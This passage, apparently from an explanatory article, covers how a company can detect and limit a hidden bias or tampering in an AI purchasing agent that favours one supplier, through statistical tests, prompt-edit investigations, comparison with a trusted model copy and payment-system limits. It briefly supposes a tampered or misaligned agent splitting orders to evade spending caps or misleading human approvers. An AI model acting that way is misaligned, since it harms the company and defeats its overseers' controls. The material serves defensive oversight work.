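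Ordinary training can create such preferences. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models to pick the better of two products, with no reward for choosing a particular shop. When one shop's name was on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good.

A constant push has the same effect whether it comes from the weight file or the serving software, so a bias in the outcomes doesn't show who caused it, and collecting more outcomes won't help. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) proves more generally that serving software can exactly imitate a differently trained model, for any pattern of answers the original model could have produced.

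Comparing the agent with other models can offer a clue, though not proof, because the models largely agreed about websites. For 10 of the 12 most common sites, no model preferred the site while another avoided it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also found that source preferences were strongly correlated across models. If the company's agent favours B and several unrelated models do not, an innocent explanation is less likely.

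### What to investigate after a positive test

The company should first save its logs, weight file, add-on files, settings and serving software, because a routine update could destroy the evidence. It should then repeat the test on new orders, because if it tested 50 suppliers at the 5% level, it can expect two or three false alarms.

Next it can look for the cause by editing the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this with an AI investigator that takes an odd behaviour, tries 5 to 15 edits and measures how often the behaviour still occurs, for roughly $1 to $2. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Tools that read activations did not help another AI predict which edits would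 matter, so prompt edits are a sensible place to start.

For the purchasing agent, the investigator could hide the suppliers' names, remove sentences from B's product page, or fill in missing facts. Song and colleagues found that agents sometimes assumed a familiar shop would be cheap when a listing had no price. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model.

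If the text doesn't explain the bias, the company can give the same test cases to a trusted copy of the model. If the copy chooses fairly, the cause is probably in the live system, and the company should compare that system's files and software with the approved versions. If the copy shows the same bias, the cause is in the approved model, and only an audit of that model and its training might show whether the bias came from an accident or from tampering.

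The date the lean began can also help. If it started the day after a software update, the company can find out who approved the update and whether they had any connection to B. But dating a change takes a lot of data. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, the company needs about 390 decisions from before the change and 390 from after it.

### Limits that work without detection

Some tampering will escape all of these tests, so the company should also limit what a tampered agent can do. Rescorla recommends planning for the worst case, in which the model is fully malicious and the damage is limited only by the abilities people have given it. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user grants. OpenAI's guidance for businesses adds that limits on an agent must still work when the agent is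 mistaken or misaligned. The payment system should therefore enforce these limits, because a limit written only in the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows it.

Suppose the agent spends at most $200,000 a year, and the payment system rejects any order that costs over 2% more than the cheapest offer that meets the requirements. Tampering then can't make the company overpay by more than about $4,000 a year, however strong it is. For this limit to hold, the payment system must take the prices and requirements from the original records, not from the agent's summary.

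A price limit does not stop the agent from sending every evenly matched order to B. That costs the company little at first, but it could drive A out of the market and let B raise its prices later. A cap on each supplier's share of the orders reduces this risk. Spending limits should also apply to monthly totals, because an agent with a $5,000 limit per order could split a $20,000 purchase into five orders.

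Tighter limits make the agent less useful, so the strictest ones belong on the few large contracts where statistical checks cannot reveal the change. For those, the company can require approval from two people, at least one of whom has compared the bids without seeing the agent's recommendation. If both rely on the agent's argument, it could mislead them both into choosing B.
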